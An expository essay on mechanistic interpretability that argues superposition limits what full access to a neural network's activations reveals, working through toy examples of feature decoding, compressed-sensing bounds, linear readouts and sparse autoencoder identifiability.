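# Superposition as a limit on what full access to a neural network's activations reveals

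## What full access to a neural network gives, and the objection from superposition

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how an artificial neural network produces its outputs by examining the computation inside it. Measurement is a large part of the work in most sciences of complicated systems, but it takes little effort here. A network is a file of numbers with a recipe for multiplying and adding them, so anyone who has the file can read every intermediate value on any input, without noise, and can change any value and run the network again. This is called full access. Neuroscientists have nothing like it, and some researchers conclude that artificial networks should be much easier to understand than brains. This conclusion is called the observability advantage. One objection to it comes from superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more variables than it has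 neurons. If the hypothesis is right, the recorded values don't include the variables worth knowing, and researchers have to infer them.

### One small layer

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the architecture behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the stream at any depth as the starting list plus the sum of everything the layers so far have added.

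A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. The feed-forward block, also called an MLP, works on one token at a time and contains the neurons. To a stream h it adds the vector

W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The original transformer used ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

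A small example has a stream of two numbers, currently (3, 1), and a block with two neurons and no constants. The first neuron has input weights 1 and −1, so it computes 3 − 1 = 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The second has input weights −1 and 2, so it computes −3 + 2 = −1, which ReLU changes to 0. These outputs, 2 and 0, are the neurons' activations. The output weights add the first neuron's activation to the second number in the stream and the second neuron's activation to the first number, so the stream becomes (3, 3).

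Full access to this layer means having the stream before and after it, the two activations and all eight weights. It also means being able to force the first neuron to 0, run the layer again and see the stream stay at (3, 1). Deliberately changing something like this and measuring the effect is called an intervention. Real models have thousands of numbers in the stream and even more neurons in each block, but they use the same kind of arithmetic.

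### The argument from full access

Chris Olah (2021), in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, listed the reasons why his work was easier than a neuroscientist's. Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, studied neurons in image-recognition networks, and his examples come from there. He gave six advantages:

1. A researcher can record the responses of all neurons to any number of stimuli, and can come back later to the very same neurons, which have not changed.
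2. A network comes with its weights as well as its wiring diagram, whereas neuroscientists who managed to map all the connections in a brain would still not know how strong each one was, or whether it excited or inhibited.
3. Many networks reuse one set of weights for many neurons (weight-tying), which leaves only about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early vision layers of the image network InceptionV1, against some 150 million in the corresponding first visual area of the human brain.
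4. A researcher can start from random noise and optimise the input until it strongly activates a chosen neuron, so that whatever appears in the resulting picture is there because it made the neuron fire more.
5. Researchers can silence neurons, force them on, or edit single connections, which is finer control than neuroscientists get from optogenetics, the technique of switching neurons with light.
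6. Everyone can study the same specimen, so that once somebody has found a car detector at a certain address in InceptionV1, every other laboratory can look at that neuron too.

As a bonus he added that the work harms no animals.

Olah has continued to make this argument. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he repeated much of the list and added that a researcher can undo every edit, but said the work is still "really hard". According to a neuroscientist's account in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), he argued in his keynote at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference, that language models are easier to study than the brain, and that people who cannot work out the models probably cannot work out the brain either. Scott Alexander's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability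 Techniques* (2026) gives the plainest version of the inference, that reverse engineering ought to be possible because the person with the computer can see the neurons, the connections and the activity.

Another argument, which I think is weaker than it looks, starts from how much neuroscientists learned with very poor access. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found that a current through certain regions of a rat's brain acted as a reward. Their electrodes were far coarser than the circuits they were stimulating, and they had no copy of the rat that they could reset and run again. If they could discover this with so little access, the argument goes, full access to a neural network should reveal much more.

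 Olds and Milner learned where to push to get an effect, which is a long way short of knowing what the neurons there compute.

Nearly every item on Olah's list treats the neuron as the unit of study. Researchers record neurons, find inputs that excite them, silence them, and share findings about them. The list's usefulness therefore depends on how informative a neuron's value is.

### Neurons and features

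Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) compares the problem of understanding neural networks with that of neuroscience, and notes that researchers can "simultaneously record the activation of every neuron in the network". But it also reports that individual neurons "do not have consistent relationships to network behavior". For example, one neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and one in a well-known vision model responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

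A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is polysemantic, but the things may seem unrelated only because the observer lacks the concept that connects them. Suppose a neuron tracks the entropy of a physical system. Its activation goes up when the system gets warmer, and also when two separate gases mix. An observer who has never studied thermodynamics would call the neuron polysemantic, even though it tracks only entropy. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire reopened the question of why neurons look polysemantic by claiming that superposition was not the cause in early models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) quotes the claim.

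Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature, the thing that a neuron may or may not match. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and wrote with one in mind, that a feature is roughly a property that would get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that both predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects it. It is enough here that both definitions treat a feature as a variable that the network itself represents and uses, whether or not anyone has found or named it. The objection needs a definition of this sort because, if features were simply whatever humans find easy to interpret, a mismatch between features and neurons might reflect only human vocabulary.

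In the simplest picture, each feature has a feature direction, a fixed pattern of activations that the network adds in when the feature is present, scaled by the feature's strength. There is some reason to hope that these directions line up with single neurons, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons different from arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis.

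The residual stream has no such coordinates. In the small layer above, we can replace the stream's two numbers, (3, 1), with their sum and difference, (4, 2), and adjust the weights to match. Both neurons still output exactly what they did before, so there is no reason to expect the stream's first number to mean anything on its own. Elhage and colleagues stress that even where a privileged basis exists, features are not guaranteed to align with it.

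### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity, an observation about neurons, is easily confused with superposition, which is one of several explanations for it.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and two features, A and B, and that at first neuron 1 carries A and neuron 2 carries B. Now turn both feature directions by 45 degrees. They are still perpendicular. Ignoring a change of scale, and taking the neurons' values before ReLU so that they can be negative, A now adds (1, 1) and B adds (−1, 1). If the features have strengths a and b, then

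neuron 1 = a − b

neuron 2 = a + b

Both neurons are now polysemantic. Neuron 2 rises with either feature, and neuron 1 rises with A and falls with B. But this is not superposition, because there are only two features in two dimensions. Adding the two neurons' values and halving the result gives exactly a, and subtracting neuron 1's value from neuron 2's and halving the result gives b.

A network can have a good reason to do this. The product of two numbers x and y equals (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, and a block of ReLU neurons can approximate each square with straight segments. The natural neurons for multiplying therefore respond to x + y and x − y. A researcher who varies x alone, then y alone, will find that the neurons react to both and may suspect that the network is short of space, when it has all the space it needs. (One could also say that x + y and x − y were the real features all along,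 and that the researcher began with the wrong pair.)

Alexander's illustration of how networks combine neurons is another case, though he does not offer it as one. Three neurons represent three concepts, with neurons 1 and 2 together meaning cat, 1 and 3 meaning chair, and 2 and 3 meaning bread. Adding the first two activations, subtracting the third and halving the result gives the exact strength of "cat", even when the chair and the bread are also present. Barez and colleagues make the general point that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves imply superposition. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that such neurons can arise even when there are no more features than neurons.

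### More features than dimensions

Superposition begins when a third feature, C, has to share the two neurons with A and B. A plane has no third perpendicular direction, so C must overlap with A, B or both. Suppose C lies along neuron 2. Then C at strength 2 produces the activations (0, 2), and so do A and B together, each at strength 1. Even a perfect recording is therefore the same in both cases. Rotating the axes does not help, because two numbers alone cannot determine three unknown feature strengths.

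It can help to know that only a few features are active on any one input, a property called sparsity, because C alone is then a better guess than A and B together. Sparsity is also why a network might benefit from storing features this way. Overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like weak activity in others, but features that seldom occur together seldom interfere.

Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks. They made up data with five features of unequal importance and trained a network ending in a ReLU to compress the features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, it began to store more of them, at angles to one another. A version without the ReLU never did this at any sparsity. Because the experimenters knew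 the features in advance, the experiment establishes that training can produce superposition. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks, and four years later Barez and colleagues still classed superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

Researchers who accept the superposition hypothesis usually get from activations to features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network trained to find a long list of candidate directions, a few of which add up to each recorded activation vector. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied one to a single-layer transformer and split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 candidate features. Finding more candidates than neurons suggests superposition but does not prove it, because the researchers choose the length of the list, and such methods can return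 interpretable directions even where there is no superposition.

### The objection

With these terms the objection is short:

1. Full access gives the value of every neuron, every number in the residual stream, and every weight.
2. The variables that explain what a network does are its features.
3. Under superposition a layer has more features than neurons, usually many more, so most features are not the value of any neuron.
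4. So full access does not give the variables that explain what the network does. Researchers have to infer them.

Even with superposition, a full recording of the activations must contain everything the later layers use, because those layers have only the same activations to work with. An interpretability researcher therefore has all the data, unlike a neuroscientist with electrodes in a few hundred cells, but does not know the code needed to read it. The researcher can test guesses about that code with as many experiments as the budget allows.

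The objection depends most on premise 3, the one that rests on a hypothesis. Without it, part of the objection remains, since features may still lie at an angle to the neurons, and the residual stream has no privileged basis for them to lie along. But some change of coordinates would then recover every feature exactly, and the researcher would have to find it. With superposition, no such change exists. Premise 2 is also open to doubt, because somebody might explain a network in terms of its neurons, or of something that is neither a neuron nor a direction.

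Olah came to think that some features may stay out of reach. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), three years after his list, he wrote that much of what is inside a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". He still had the same access, but he worried that most features might be so rare that no practical method of inference would ever find them.

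## Reading features back when their directions are known

To get from activations to features, a researcher has to find the feature directions and then use them to work out how strongly each feature is active on a given input. The second step is easier, and we can study it separately by assuming we have a correct list of all the directions. Is full access to the activations then enough to recover the feature values?

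If each feature adds its direction to the activations in proportion to its strength, then

h = Wf

Here h is the list of a layer's d activations, which full access gives exactly, and f is the list of the strengths of all n features on this input. W is a table with d rows and n columns, where each column is the direction of one feature. It is not one of the network's own weight tables. We know h, assume we also know W, and want to find f. Under superposition n is larger than d, so infinitely many lists f give the same h.

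The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that features add up like this. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish it from a stronger claim that people often confuse with it, which is that a linear calculation can also recover the features.

### Three features in two neurons

The smallest useful example has two neurons and three features, A, B and C, whose directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart:

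A = (1, 0)

B = (−1/2, √3/2)

C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The feature strengths must be zero or positive, though the two activations can be negative. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) presents the same three directions as red, green and blue, encoded in two numbers.

The obvious way to read a feature is to multiply h by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and add up the results. A feature at strength 1 contributes 1 to its own readout and −1/2 to each of the other two, which is the interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through what happens when a ReLU follows the readout:

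| Active features | Activations h | Readouts for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B at 1 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| A, B and C at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the ReLU removes all the interference and the readout is exact at any strength. With two equally strong features, the readout identifies both but halves their strengths. If their strengths differ, it can miss the weaker one. For example, if A is at 1 and B at 0.4, the readout for B is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the ReLU turns into 0.

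These errors come from the decoder, because the two activations contain the right answer. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that h uniquely determines the strengths if at most two of the three features are active. One way to recover the strengths is to subtract the lowest of the three readouts from all three, then multiply by 2/3. For A and B at 1, the readouts are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. Subtracting gives 3/2, 3/2 and 0, and multiplying gives 1, 1 and 0. For A at 1 and B at 0.4, the readouts are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, and the same rule gives 1, 0.4 and 0.

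When all three features are active, no rule can recover their values from h. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every feature does not change h. Setting all three features to 1 therefore gives the same h as setting them all to 0. In the colour version, a salmon pink has the same two coordinates as a dark red.

The rule also depends on the strengths being non-negative. Together, A and B at strength 1 produce the vector (1/2, √3/2), which is the direction of C with its sign reversed. If strengths could be negative, C at −1 would produce the same activations with one active feature instead of two, and choosing the sparser explanation would give the wrong answer.

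Better recording would not help with any of this. Assuming that at most two features are active and that none is negative settles the answer. This recording of h cannot confirm that assumption, because the rival explanations predict the same h.

### When the sparse answer is unique

Suppose two different lists, f and g, each have at most k active features and produce the same activations. Then W(f − g) = 0. Since f − g has at most 2k nonzero entries, some set of 2k or fewer feature directions must cancel out when added in the right proportions. If no such set exists, no two lists this sparse can produce the same activations, so h determines f. This is the standard uniqueness condition from sparse coding, the study of how to write data as sums of a few items from a long list.

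In the example, any two directions are independent but all three cancel, so the condition holds only for k = 1. The extra assumption that strengths are non-negative raises the limit to two active features. Any d + 1 directions in d dimensions can cancel, so when n exceeds d, the condition can hold only if k is at most half of d.

Knowing that the answer is unique does not provide a way to find it, and trying every possible set of k features is infeasible when there are many features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, under which W roughly preserves the length of every list with few active features. With this property, practical algorithms find the right list. One of them, basis pursuit, picks the list that reproduces h with the smallest total strength, ignoring signs. In the small example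 with A and B at 1, the candidates are (1 + t, 1 + t, t) for any number t. If strengths cannot be negative, the smallest total is at t = 0, which is correct. If they can, it is at t = −1, which wrongly gives C alone at −1.

The main result of compressed sensing, which Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others worked out in the 2000s, is that this approach needs surprisingly few dimensions. Basis pursuit recovers every list with at most k active features exactly if the directions are suitable, for example random, and the width d is of order

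k log(n/k)

The total number of features, n, appears only inside a logarithm. This is plausible because identifying which k of the n features are active takes at least k log₂(n/k) bits, although bits are not the same as dimensions.

The directions in a trained network are not random, so the theorem does not automatically apply to them. Shi and colleagues stress that the property must be checked for each network. The 120-degree example shows why, since its three directions are as far apart as they can be in a plane and still cancel. Checking is also hard, because finding the smallest set of directions that cancel is usually intractable.

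### What a single linear readout needs

Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for every input. A linear readout instead takes a weighted sum of the activations, using one fixed set of weights per feature. Most researchers use linear readouts to test whether a layer represents a named property. Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be for linear readouts to recover all n features, within a fixed error, on every input with at most k active features. They proved that a width of order k² log n is enough, and that the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k).

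The factor of k² comes from interference adding up across the k active features. If any two directions overlap by at most μ, these features can disturb a readout by as much as kμ. To keep the disturbance below an error ε, μ must be smaller than ε/k. Fitting n directions with overlaps that small takes a width of order (log n)/μ², which is k² (log n)/ε². The lower bound is harder to prove because the weights that read a feature need not match the direction that writes it. Garg and colleagues show that no choice of the two avoids a width that grows nearly quadratically with k.

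Adding a constant and a ReLU to the readout does not lower the order of the required width either. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so if its output separates the inputs that have a feature from those that do not, the plain weighted sum already separated them. The ReLU helped in the example because it can greatly reduce the average error, even though the width needed for the worst combination of features stays at nearly the same order. Shi and colleagues put two features in a single neuron, pointing in opposite directions, each active independently with a small probability p. A ReLU decoder goes wrong only when both are active, which happens with probability p². The best linear readout leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are.

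Requiring the readout to work for every combination of active features is strict, because among a million features there will be some set whose interference all adds up in the same direction. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) requires only that the readout work with high probability for any one given set of active features. If the directions are also random, a width of order k log n is enough, because interference of random sign mostly cancels and so grows with √k instead of k. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the same difference between worst and typical cases for a ReLU readout that identifies which features are active. It can handle a number of active features of order √d in the worst case, if the directions are sufficiently well spread, and up to order d/log n in the typical case.

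### A million features, fifty of them active

The widths below are for a million features with 50 active at once. They use natural logarithms and omit each formula's constant factor and, for the linear readouts, the dependence on the permitted error.

| Decoder | What it must recover | Order of width | Figure without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | Every combination, exactly | k log(n/k) | 500 |
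| Linear readout | A typical combination, with random directions | k log n | 690 |
| Linear readout | Every combination | between (k²/log k) log(n/k) and k² log n | 6,300 to 35,000 |

Barin-Pacela and colleagues did a similar calculation for 100 active features, also without constants. They got about 920 dimensions for sparse optimisation and 20,000 for a linear readout. The width they give as typical for a transformer, 4,096, is between the two. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) also omitted the constants when they drew the compressed-sensing limit for the widths of real models in *From superposition to sparse codes*.

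The constants matter a good deal. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, sparse recovery began to work when the width was about twice k log(n/k), which raises the estimate from 500 dimensions to 1,000. Vompa's formula, which has explicit constants, gives about 7,600 dimensions instead of 690 for errors below one half, no noise and a 99% chance of success. With the same permitted error and its own constants, the construction behind the worst-case upper bound of Garg and colleagues needs about 550,000, at which point superposition saves less than half the neurons. The last two widths are sufficient, but smaller ones may be too.

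If a network has a width of 4,096, its feature directions are random, and 50 features are active at strength 1, the interference in a plain readout of any other feature has a standard deviation of √50/64, or about 0.11. Counting a feature as present when its readout exceeds 0.5 would then produce a false alarm for roughly one in 330,000 inactive features. Among a million features, that is about three false alarms alongside the 50 features that are really active. This error rate would be acceptable for many purposes, even though the width is well below the worst-case figures in the table.

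Real features are probably harder to read back than random ones. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar directions because they tend to occur together. The overlap does little harm when both are present, and may even help, but it makes "Christmas in July" harder to read correctly. The number of features in a language model and the number active at once are also unknown, so all of these calculations show what is possible for given values of n and k and are not measurements of any actual model.

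### Why one pass is worse than several

A sparse autoencoder, the usual tool for this job, does not solve an optimisation problem for each input. Its encoder computes

ReLU(Vh + b)

where V holds one set of readout weights for each latent (each entry in its list of candidate features) and b holds constants. All the strengths come out in one pass. This is fast, but the encoder makes avoidable errors even if its list of directions is perfect.

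The three-feature example shows where it fails. Let h₁ and h₂ be the two activations. The strength of A is h₁ + h₂/√3 when A is active with B, and h₁ − h₂/√3 when A is active with C. Reading A correctly therefore requires knowing which of the other two is present, and a fixed set of weights cannot both add and subtract the same term. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved more generally that when two or more features can be active at once and there are more features than dimensions, an encoder of this form cannot recover every sparse list, even where compressed sensing guarantees that recovery is possible.

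Iterative sparse inference avoids the problem by repeatedly correcting an estimate. It starts with a guess, computes the activations that guess would produce, subtracts them from the real ones, and reads the features again from the remainder, adding the result to the estimate. For A and B at 1, the first pass gives 1/2 for each, the same as the ReLU readout. Those estimates account for half of h. Reading the other half adds 1/4 to each, the next pass adds 1/8, and the estimates approach 1. With A at 1 and B at 0.4, the first pass gives A at 0.8 and misses B. After subtracting A's estimated contribution, the second pass reads B at 0.3, and later passes converge to the true values of both.

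Statisticians call a closely related effect explaining away. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a lawn that could be wet from rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely, and because rain would explain the wet lawn, the lawn becomes weaker evidence for the sprinkler, which is now less likely. How much one piece of evidence should count therefore depends on the others, but a one-pass encoder fixes the weight of each activation in advance.

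Vafaii and colleagues proved a version of this for features that are either on or off, with random noise added to the activations. If a feature's direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to that of some other feature, then no function of a single weighted sum of the activations gives, for every input, the exact probability that the feature is on. The proof covers most common sparse autoencoders but not TopK ones, which keep only a fixed number of the largest readouts, so whether a latent is kept depends on the others. In our example, TopK would still get the strengths wrong, because the readouts it keeps come from fixed weighted sums.

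Amortised inference means training an encoder to predict the result of an optimisation instead of running the optimisation each time. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero when the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return the best sparse list for every activation vector.

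O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. They gave each method the true directions and scored it by the correlation between the feature strengths it returned and the real ones. Encoders with an extra layer of neurons scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one-pass encoder. A method that started with the one-pass answer and optimised it for each input scored highest. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran an iterative method with the true directions on problems with between 50 and 10,000 features, and the correlation was always at least 0.95.

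Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested combinations of features that were absent from the training data. An encoder trained only on examples where feature 1 appears with feature 2 may learn to use signs of feature 2 as evidence for feature 1, and will then make errors when feature 1 appears with feature 3. An iterative method given the true directions uses no training data, so it can't learn this false association. When they used its output to predict whether one chosen feature was above a threshold, the predictions were correct about 97% of the time on the new combinations.

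Iteration takes more computation than an ordinary encoder, since each round of Vompa's version takes about as much as one pass of the encoder. A researcher with full access and a correct list of directions could usually run it on the inputs that matter. So when the directions are known, the observability advantage mostly remains, provided that few enough features are active and their directions do not cancel.

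The most powerful decoder available may not be the best choice for a researcher. Each neuron in the network's next feed-forward block takes one weighted sum and applies a nonlinearity, much as a one-pass encoder does. If only a long search can recover a feature's value, the next block cannot read that value directly, and the network may not use the feature at that point at all. O'Neill and colleagues report this worry as the reason for keeping encoders simple, but find it too restrictive, because the activations are themselves the product of many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. Vompa adds that transformers can in principle decode iteratively over several layers, though the extent to which language models do so is unknown. The network also has less to compute than the researcher does, since a block with a few thousand neurons takes only a few thousand weighted sums and never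 has to produce separate values for a million features.

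## Why the feature directions themselves have to be inferred

The calculations so far started from a correct W, the table of feature directions, but a trained network does not come with one. Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well, and nobody records the feature directions along the way. The architecture does not supply them either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that attention heads, like neurons, are polysemantic, and that whole layers seem too coarse to be natural units.

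A researcher who has a concept in mind can collect inputs with and without it and look for a direction that separates the two sets. This works for one concept at a time, and only for concepts somebody has thought of. To find the rest, researchers have to estimate the directions and the feature strengths together from the activations alone.

### Fitting a dictionary

Statisticians and neuroscientists already had a name for this problem, sparse dictionary learning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied it to language models. If superposition relies on sparsity, directions whose sparse sums reproduce the activations may well be the network's features. With a sparse autoencoder the procedure has four steps:

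1. Run the network on a large body of text and record a layer's activation vector h at each token. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion vectors.
2. Choose the number of latents, m. They tried sizes from 512 to 131,072.
3. Set up an encoder, which computes the strengths z = ReLU(V(h − c) + b), and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations as ĥ = Uz + c. The columns of U are the candidate directions, and each has length 1. The constants c are the same in both halves.
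4. Adjust U, V, b and c by gradient descent to minimise the average, over all recorded vectors, of

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. λ sets how much error to accept for a lower penalty. The columns of U need a fixed length because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

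The penalty sums the latents' strengths instead of counting the active latents, because a count changes in jumps and gradient descent cannot work with it. Penalizing the sum makes every strength come out too low. For a single latent whose true strength is a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty, but then someone has to choose k, the number of latents to keep.

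Full access guarantees the right numbers only in step 1. The researcher guesses m and λ, and U and V are estimates. The loss has no term for what the network does with its activations, so Bricken and colleagues could use the latents' effects on the output as a separate check. They looked for a single measure of a dictionary's quality and found none that satisfied them. For example, dictionaries with a low reconstruction error and hundreds of active latents could score better than sparser ones on the group's information measure.

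### What the activations leave open

A dictionary could reproduce every activation vector perfectly from a few latents and still have the wrong directions. The directions are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible set of them.

Hillar and Sommer (2011) note at the start of *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that two ambiguities always remain. Listing the features in a different order leaves the activations unchanged, as does doubling a direction while halving its strengths. Both ambiguities are harmless, and fixing the length of each direction and requiring non-negative strengths removes the second.

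A small example shows a harmful one. Every input contains one shape in one colour. The colour is red or blue, the shape is a circle or a square, and the network stores these four features along four perpendicular directions of length 1. There is no superposition here, and a red circle simply gives h = red + circle. Compare the true dictionary with one that has an entry for each combination, such as (red + circle)/√2, where dividing by √2 makes the length 1:

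| Dictionary | Code for a red circle | Reconstruction error | Penalty, before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, circle, square | Red at 1, circle at 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Four colour-shape combinations | Red circle at √2 | 0 | about 1.41 |

The other three inputs give the same figures, so the combinations have the lower loss. An ordinary encoder can also compute the strengths of these combinations. For the "red circle" latent, it adds the red and circle components of h, subtracts 1, multiplies by √2 and applies a ReLU. The result is √2 for a red circle and 0 for the other three inputs.

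If a later neuron responds to red things of any shape, the network uses colour as a variable, not "red circle". The autoencoder has then found the wrong variables, even though every recorded activation was exact. Both dictionaries have four entries, so their size does not explain the error. A dictionary with eight entries would have room for the colours, the shapes and the combinations, but coding a red circle by its combination would still incur a smaller sparsity penalty. A TopK autoencoder does no better, because with k = 1 the true dictionary cannot reproduce the data, and with k = 2 both dictionaries reproduce it equally well.

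Different inputs, such as some that are red with no shape, can help because the combinations can't reproduce them exactly. The best non-negative sum of the combinations leaves a third of the squared length of "red" unexplained. Whether this error outweighs the combinations' advantage on the other inputs depends on λ and on how common shapeless inputs are.

The LessWrong forum post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested this in tiny networks that stored two pairs of features in two dimensions, with one feature from each pair active on every input. Autoencoders trained on the hidden activations nearly always learned combinations of features, even when the strengths of the two active features varied independently. When three quarters of the inputs had only one active feature, more autoencoders found the original directions, but not reliably. Adding a penalty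 on similar directions made no difference.

One commenter replied that the autoencoders had succeeded, because their training data contained no trace of the directions the experimenters had in mind. I think this is right for the version in which the two strengths were always equal, and one of the post's authors conceded it. The reply is less clearly right when the strengths are independent. The activations then fill a square evenly, and its sides line up with the original directions, so a method that looked for statistically independent coordinates could find them. The sparsity penalty favors the diagonals instead, because its average over the square is about 0.94 for the diagonals and 1 for the original directions.

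Correlations between features cause further trouble. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, observe that nobody can separate two features that are always active together. They also describe what happens when one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". If x and y are the strengths of "animal" and "dog", then for any positive number t

x·animal + y·dog = (x + ty)·animal + y·(dog − t·animal)

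Both sides use the same two latents on the same inputs, so we cannot choose between them by counting active latents. Which one the autoencoder finds need not matter to a researcher who only wants to detect dogs. But it does matter to one who adds the "dog" direction to the activations to see what changes, because the version on the right also subtracts some "animal".

### When the directions are unique

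Hillar and Sommer proved that enough data can determine the feature directions. They assume that every input has at most k active features and that no combination of 2k or fewer directions can cancel out, the same condition that makes decoding unique when the directions are known. They also assume that the data include enough examples of every possible set of k features, at varied strengths. Any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly, with at most k active entries per input, must then match the true one except for the order and scale of its entries.

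When only one feature is active at a time (k = 1), every activation vector is a multiple of one feature direction, so the directions can be read directly from the activations. When two are active (k = 2), inputs with features A and B at varying strengths fill part of a plane, and any alternative dictionary needs two of its own entries to cover that plane. Inputs with A and C fill part of another plane, and the two planes intersect along the direction of A.

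In the colour-and-shape example the feature strengths never vary, so all red circles produce the same point and there are no planes to intersect. If the strengths varied independently, each colour-shape pair would produce a plane, and the red direction would be the line where the red-circle and red-square planes meet. The true dictionary would then be the only four-entry dictionary that could reproduce every point using two entries at a time. Even independent strengths would not identify the directions in the toy networks from LessWrong, because a two-dimensional layer contains only one plane.

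The theorem assumes far more data than is available. With randomly drawn strengths, (k + 1) examples of each set of k features are enough. That comes to 18 examples for four features with two active, but about 10²³⁷ for a million features with 50 active. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the proof relies on having every combination of 50 features, and no body of text contains them all.

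Hillar and Sommer also assume that the number of features is known. Peng and colleagues relax this assumption. They require that strengths vary freely within every set of K features, where K is the largest number active at once, and that the directions are far enough from cancelling. Under these conditions, no dictionary whose directions are also far enough from cancelling can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer than K active entries, and any dictionary with fewer entries than there are features must sometimes use at least 2K active entries. The colour-shape combinations use one active entry in place of two, but they do not contradict the theorem, because its conditions fail when the strengths are fixed and red never occurs with blue.

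Their second result concerns dictionaries too small to hold every feature, which is the usual case. If the researcher sets the sparsity correctly, and any two features are each sometimes active without the other, a small dictionary still recovers the most common features, meaning those whose frequency exceeds the combined frequency of all the omitted features by some constant factor. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², a dictionary with 131,072 entries provably recovers only about 360 features, ignoring the constant. Peng and colleagues found that autoencoders did much better than this in simulations, and suspect that the bound is loose.

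These theorems are about dictionaries that fit well, whereas a sparse autoencoder is a particular encoder trained on a particular loss. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out the best solution for a simplified autoencoder without constants or a sparsity penalty. When overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true directions are among the best solutions, but the strengths can be badly wrong. In one of their examples, three directions 120 degrees apart have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. (I would not blame the autoencoder for that one, since no decoder can read these directions when all three features are active.)

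Cui and colleagues proved that the true directions are the only best solution in the limit of extreme sparsity, where two features are almost never active together. This is the k = 1 case again, in which each activation vector already points along a feature direction. Ordinary text isn't this sparse, because a single word can be in French, in a heading and in a legal document at once.

Even if the true directions give the lowest loss, training may not reach them. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) analyses spurious minima, which are dictionaries that no small change can improve, even though a better dictionary exists. In its simulations, TopK and related autoencoders recovered 98.8% to 99.7% of the true features when few were active at a time, but recovery was harder when features were often active together.

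Another kind of theorem starts from the network's training rather than its activations. Klindt and colleagues build on a 2024 result by Reizinger and colleagues about networks trained to classify objects. Under certain assumptions about how the world generates the data, a network that reaches the lowest possible classification loss represents the underlying variables up to a linear transformation. This would explain why features are directions. But the theorem assumes that the layer has as many dimensions as there are variables, and in superposition it has fewer.

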